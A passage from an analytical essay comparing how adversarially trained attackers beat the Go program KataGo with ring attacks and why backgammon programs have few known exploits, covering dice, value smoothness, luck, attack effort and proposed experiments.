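One possible reason for the contrast is that dice take a backgammon program into positions it would never choose. Strehl found little benefit in adding deliberate exploration to PureTD's training, because the dice and the many stages of training already supplied enough variation. Go has no dice, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo explored too little because it always faced an equally strong opponent that reasoned in the same way. Its method of judging groups could then work in almost every training game and still fail on groups that form rings.

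Wu's repair is good evidence that the mix of training positions matters. Starting one game in 1,250 from a ring position was enough to stop the original attacker. Such rings were probably much rarer in ordinary self-play, because the addition would have made little difference if they had already appeared about that often.

Backgammon programs have the same gap, which is a problem for this explanation. Even with dice, their self-play produces too few extreme back games for the programs to learn to play these well. A superbackgame needs a long run of unusual choices as well as unusual rolls. Strehl judged exploration by its effect on average strength, which such rare positions hardly change.

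Michel improved GNU Backgammon's play in containment positions by adding 700 to 800 training examples, much as Wu added examples of rings in Go. Researchers then trained new attackers against the repaired Go program and found variants of the attack that still worked, but nobody has tested Michel's repair that way.

Dice probably make a backgammon program reliable over a wider range of ordinary positions, but an exploiter would aim for positions outside that range. KataGo was exploited even though it was also extremely reliable in ordinary games.

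### Smooth values

Dice also smooth the values of positions, as Tesauro argued, so a single bad move in backgammon usually loses only a fraction of a point. Under perfect play, a Go position is either won or lost (apart from ties under some rules), and one stone can decide whether a group that covers much of the board is captured.

The ring attack depends on such a reversal. Count a win in Go as +1 and a loss as −1, and suppose the game is even at the start. The attacker's early moves are so poor that a sound opponent would win, so they lower its value from 0 to −1. When KataGo then misplays the ring, the value jumps from −1 to +1. If the trap works with probability $p$, the attacker's average result is

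$$2p - 1$$

With $p$ = 0.973, this is +0.946. The attacker gives up everything it has at the start and still gains overall, because KataGo's mistake is worth twice what the attacker gave up.

A backgammon player can't count on a mistake of that size. Without the doubling cube, a single roll typically changes the value of a position by about 0.19 points. An opponent who gave away a whole point to set a trap would rarely win it back in one move.

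However, dice smooth only the true value of a position. A network's estimate can still be far from that value, as it sometimes was in GNU Backgammon's old crashed network. Even small errors can add up in a long back game, and the cube can multiply them. Smooth values therefore limit the damage from a single mistake in a normal position but offer much less protection in a long game that the program misunderstands throughout.

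### How far an opponent can steer

The Go attacker can place a stone on almost any empty point, and only KataGo's replies can disrupt its plan. A backgammon player doesn't choose the roll, and an average roll allows about 20 legal plays. Some rolls allow only one or none.

Suppose a plan takes $n$ turns, and on each turn there is a chance $q$ that the dice ruin it. If these chances are independent, the plan survives with probability

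$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ = 10%, a plan of ten turns survives 35% of the time and a plan of thirty turns only 4%. If the thirty-turn plan gives up an average of 0.02 points per game, it has to gain nearly half a point each time it works. The same arithmetic would hurt the ring attack. In one of Wang and colleagues' sample games, KataGo's forecast was still swinging between moves 248 and 272, so the attacker had made more than 120 moves. If each of those moves had a 1% chance of ruining the plan, it would survive only 30% of the time. (The values of $q$ are invented.)

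The objection is that a back game doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. A player who wants more checkers sent back may welcome many rolls that would be bad in a normal game. One roll may delay the plan without ruining it, and different rolls can lead to the same kind of position. The program may also help by hitting every blot it can. For such a plan, $q$ could be far below 10%.

Nobody has measured how often a determined player can reach an extreme back game against a strong program. The only figures come from matches in which neither side was trying to reach one. PureTD had 30 runaway games in 10 million against GNU Backgammon with one turn of look-ahead. An exploiter would have to make such games more than 300 times as common to get one in every thousand games. That may be possible for a player who seeks them out, since normal players avoid them.

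The ring attack doesn't rely on replaying a memorised game, so it matters little that dice prevent such replays in backgammon. Pelrine learned a general method and adapted it to KataGo's moves, and a backgammon exploiter could do the same.

### Connections across the board

To tell whether a large Go group is safe, a player has to trace its connections, which may branch or loop across the whole board. Backgammon is played along a single track of 24 points, and a complete block needs only six points in a row. Perhaps Go contains more patterns that a network can misread.

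Wu proposed that KataGo had learned a local method for judging groups. In a convolutional network, information about a group has to travel from point to point. The network can add up the empty points next to a group that branches like a tree, but if the group forms a ring, the same information can travel all the way around, and the network may count it twice and judge the group safer than it is. A typical backgammon network doesn't pass information between points this way, because every unit in its first hidden layer receives information from the whole board.

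To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared how KataGo's network responded to a ring position and to one that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. A few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and training on ring positions had changed mainly those parts. This supports the idea that the ring itself caused KataGo's errors.

The vision transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, as a convolutional network does, but it still lost 78% of its games to a ring attack. It misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board. The flaw therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, although long connections may be hard for any network to learn.

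The attack that wins two stones is a stronger objection, because the stones involved are close together. KataGo gives them away and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid a move that would repeat an earlier whole-board position. It makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks such illegal moves. Go programs can therefore have serious blind spots that don't involve long connections.

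Backgammon also has features that depend on the whole board, and programs have misjudged them, as Snowie did with timing. The difference in structure helps explain why rings are hard for Go programs, but it doesn't explain why the weak spots in backgammon programs have led to so few known exploits.

### Luck as a mask

If either of the remaining two explanations is right, the contrast between Go and backgammon is smaller than it seems. Someone could exploit a backgammon program for a long time without anyone noticing, because the dice decide so many games.

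The intervals in Strehl's matches imply that the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points without the cube and 2.9 with it. The table shows how this affects an exploiter in games with the cube.

| Exploiter's true edge per game | Chance of being ahead after 100 games | Games needed for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57% | 13,500 |
| 0.10 | 63% | 3,400 |
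| 0.25 | 81% | 540 |
| 0.50 | 96% | 135 |
| 1.00 | over 99.9% | 34 |

An edge of 0.25 points per game is very large, about what Robertie expected TD-Gammon 1.0 to lose against world-class players. Yet an exploiter with that edge would still be behind after 100 games about one time in five. A winning streak of ordinary length would therefore not prove to the exploiter or to other players that the exploit worked.

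In Go, ten games are enough. A player who wins 97% of games will win at least nine out of ten about 96% of the time, while two equal players produce such a score only about 1% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the lack of luck. Suppose KataGo had played the same games against the attacker, but a random device had then reversed 45% of the results. The attacker's win rate would be

$$0.973 \times 0.55 + 0.027 \times 0.45 \approx 0.547$$

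It would take about 450 games for that score to be two standard errors above 50%. KataGo's weakness would be exactly the same, but people would have found it much harder to notice.

Having the program analyse the moves doesn't solve the problem, because it is likely to miss the very errors that the exploiter is using.

In practice, luck can hide an edge of a tenth or a quarter of a point per game, but an edge of a full point would show within one or two long sessions. People have played these programs for money for decades, so if a simple method worked that well against the current ones, it would probably be known, provided that somebody had tried it. Computer matches of millions of games can detect much smaller edges, but in the published matches the opponents were ordinary strong programs.

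### Unequal attack effort

Ordinary use can reveal little about a program's flaws. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before their attack. Pelrine could carry out the ring attack unaided once the attacker had demonstrated it, so people had the skill to do it but had not thought of trying it.

The evidence about backgammon programs comes mostly from matches against other programs, analysis of normal games and the experience of human players. The same kinds of evidence existed for KataGo before 2022 and would have made it look safe too.

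Backgammon players knew of a weakness they could try to exploit. Woolsey described the programs' trouble with back games in 2000, and Chow reported that some players had deliberately used such positions to beat older versions. Go players had no similar warning about rings of stones. Backgammon programs have therefore faced people looking for a known weakness over a longer period, often with money at stake. The lack of an established method for beating the current versions is some evidence of their strength. But the known weakness may not be the easiest to exploit, and luck makes it hard for players to tell whether a method works.

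Wang and colleagues warned that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but trained attackers have also succeeded in a game of chance. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker by self-play. New attackers won about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against much later ones, so self-play had made Solly harder to exploit but not unexploitable. The method of training attackers carries over to backgammon, but the figures don't, because players in Liar's Poker hide information from each other and predictability is itself a weakness.

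### Which explanations have the most support

Unequal attack effort is the best-supported explanation, because KataGo provides a direct comparison. It looked sturdy after three years of normal use, and then a trained attacker beat it almost every time. Luck is the next best-supported, since its effect follows from simple arithmetic, but it can hide only moderate edges and can't explain why backgammon programs haven't collapsed as completely as KataGo did. These explanations show that the record would look much the same if an undiscovered method could win a tenth of a point per game against backgammon programs, but they don't show that the programs are exploitable.

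The most convincing reason to think backgammon differs from Go here is that players have limited ability to steer the game, followed by the smoothness of position values. Both follow from the rules and hold however a program learns. Together they make it very unlikely that a player who loses to amateurs could win 97% of games against a strong backgammon program. An exploiter might still gain a smaller but steady advantage, and nobody has measured how much protection these properties give.

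The explanation based on long connections has less support. It fits the rings well, but the transformer had the same weakness, and the attack that wins two stones does not need long connections. The explanation based on variety in training has the least support. Dice clearly help a program learn ordinary backgammon, but they have not produced enough of the positions that an exploiter would aim for.

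### Experiments that would separate them

The most useful experiment would train attackers against a frozen backgammon network. Backgammon programs would then be attacked with as much effort as Go programs have been, and enough games would keep luck from hiding a weakness. In Go, the attacker needed 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The same share of PureTD's training would be about 35 million games, or ten hours on Strehl's workstation, plus the time to compute the frozen opponent's moves.

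A win alone wouldn't prove that the attacker had found a specific flaw, because the attacker might just have become a better player. Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. The equivalent evidence in backgammon would be an attacker, trained against GNU Backgammon, that wins more from it than PureTD does but loses to PureTD. A control program with the same amount of ordinary self-play training would show how much of the gain came from general skill.

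One attacker wouldn't be enough either. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, three attackers did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat those versions. *GARIP* (2026) describes a suitable pattern for repeated tests, in which new attackers are trained against frozen self-play programs in Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex, with eight separate runs. Random openings and some randomness in the moves prevent an attacker from winning every game with one memorised line, so its win rate gives a graded measure of the program's weakness.

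The test matches should play each sequence of dice rolls twice, with the players swapping sides, and subtract the estimated luck from the results. Strehl used this method, with a million games per match, to measure differences between successive versions of PureTD to within about 0.0003 points per game. The margin would be wider for an attacker that aimed for back games, because the luck estimates are poor in those games, but the result would still be unbiased. Starting without the cube and then adding it with a cap on the stakes would be sensible. The contrast with Go would look real if several well-trained attackers gained only a few thousandths of a point more than the control. If they gained several tenths, the apparent contrast would have come mainly from unequal effort and luck.

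A second experiment could test the effect of variety in training without changing the game. A programmer could train one network on games with fresh dice and another on games that reuse a small set of dice sequences. The second network would see fewer kinds of position, but PureTD would still compute exact targets by averaging over all 21 rolls, whichever one was played. Attackers could then train against both networks under the normal rules. If the second network proved much easier to exploit, even after allowing for any difference in general strength, there would be stronger evidence than there is now that variety from the dice helps networks resist exploitation.

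Researchers could test the opposite change in Go by giving each stone a small chance of landing on a random empty point next to the one the player chose. They could first play the existing ring attacker against KataGo under this rule, with slips on 1%, 2% and 5% of moves by both sides. They would then need to retrain the attacker, since it might learn a plan that survives slips. If even retrained attackers mostly failed against the unchanged KataGo, the limits on steering would explain much of backgammon's resistance. If they still won most games, those limits would be a weak defence.

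Slips would also make the values in Go smoother, but a network would need new training to benefit. An 11 × 11 board would reduce the computation needed, and the transformer misjudged rings even at that size. One network could train on games with slips and learn values that allow for them. Another could train on games with equally many random moves but learn the values of normal Go. Both would train on similar positions, but only the first would learn smoothed values. Attackers would then play the first network with slips and the second without them. A large difference in their success would point to smooth values or steering, and the earlier test with the frozen KataGo would help distinguish between the two.

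An experiment with Hex could separate the effect of long connections from the effect of chance. Each player in Hex tries to link two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces, so connections matter even more than in Go. Researchers could add luck by tossing a coin before each turn to decide who moves, then train networks of the same size on the versions with and without coin tosses and attack them with equal effort. If the networks trained with coin tosses were also easy to exploit, chance alone wouldn't protect a program from misreading connections, and backgammon's simple track would look more important.
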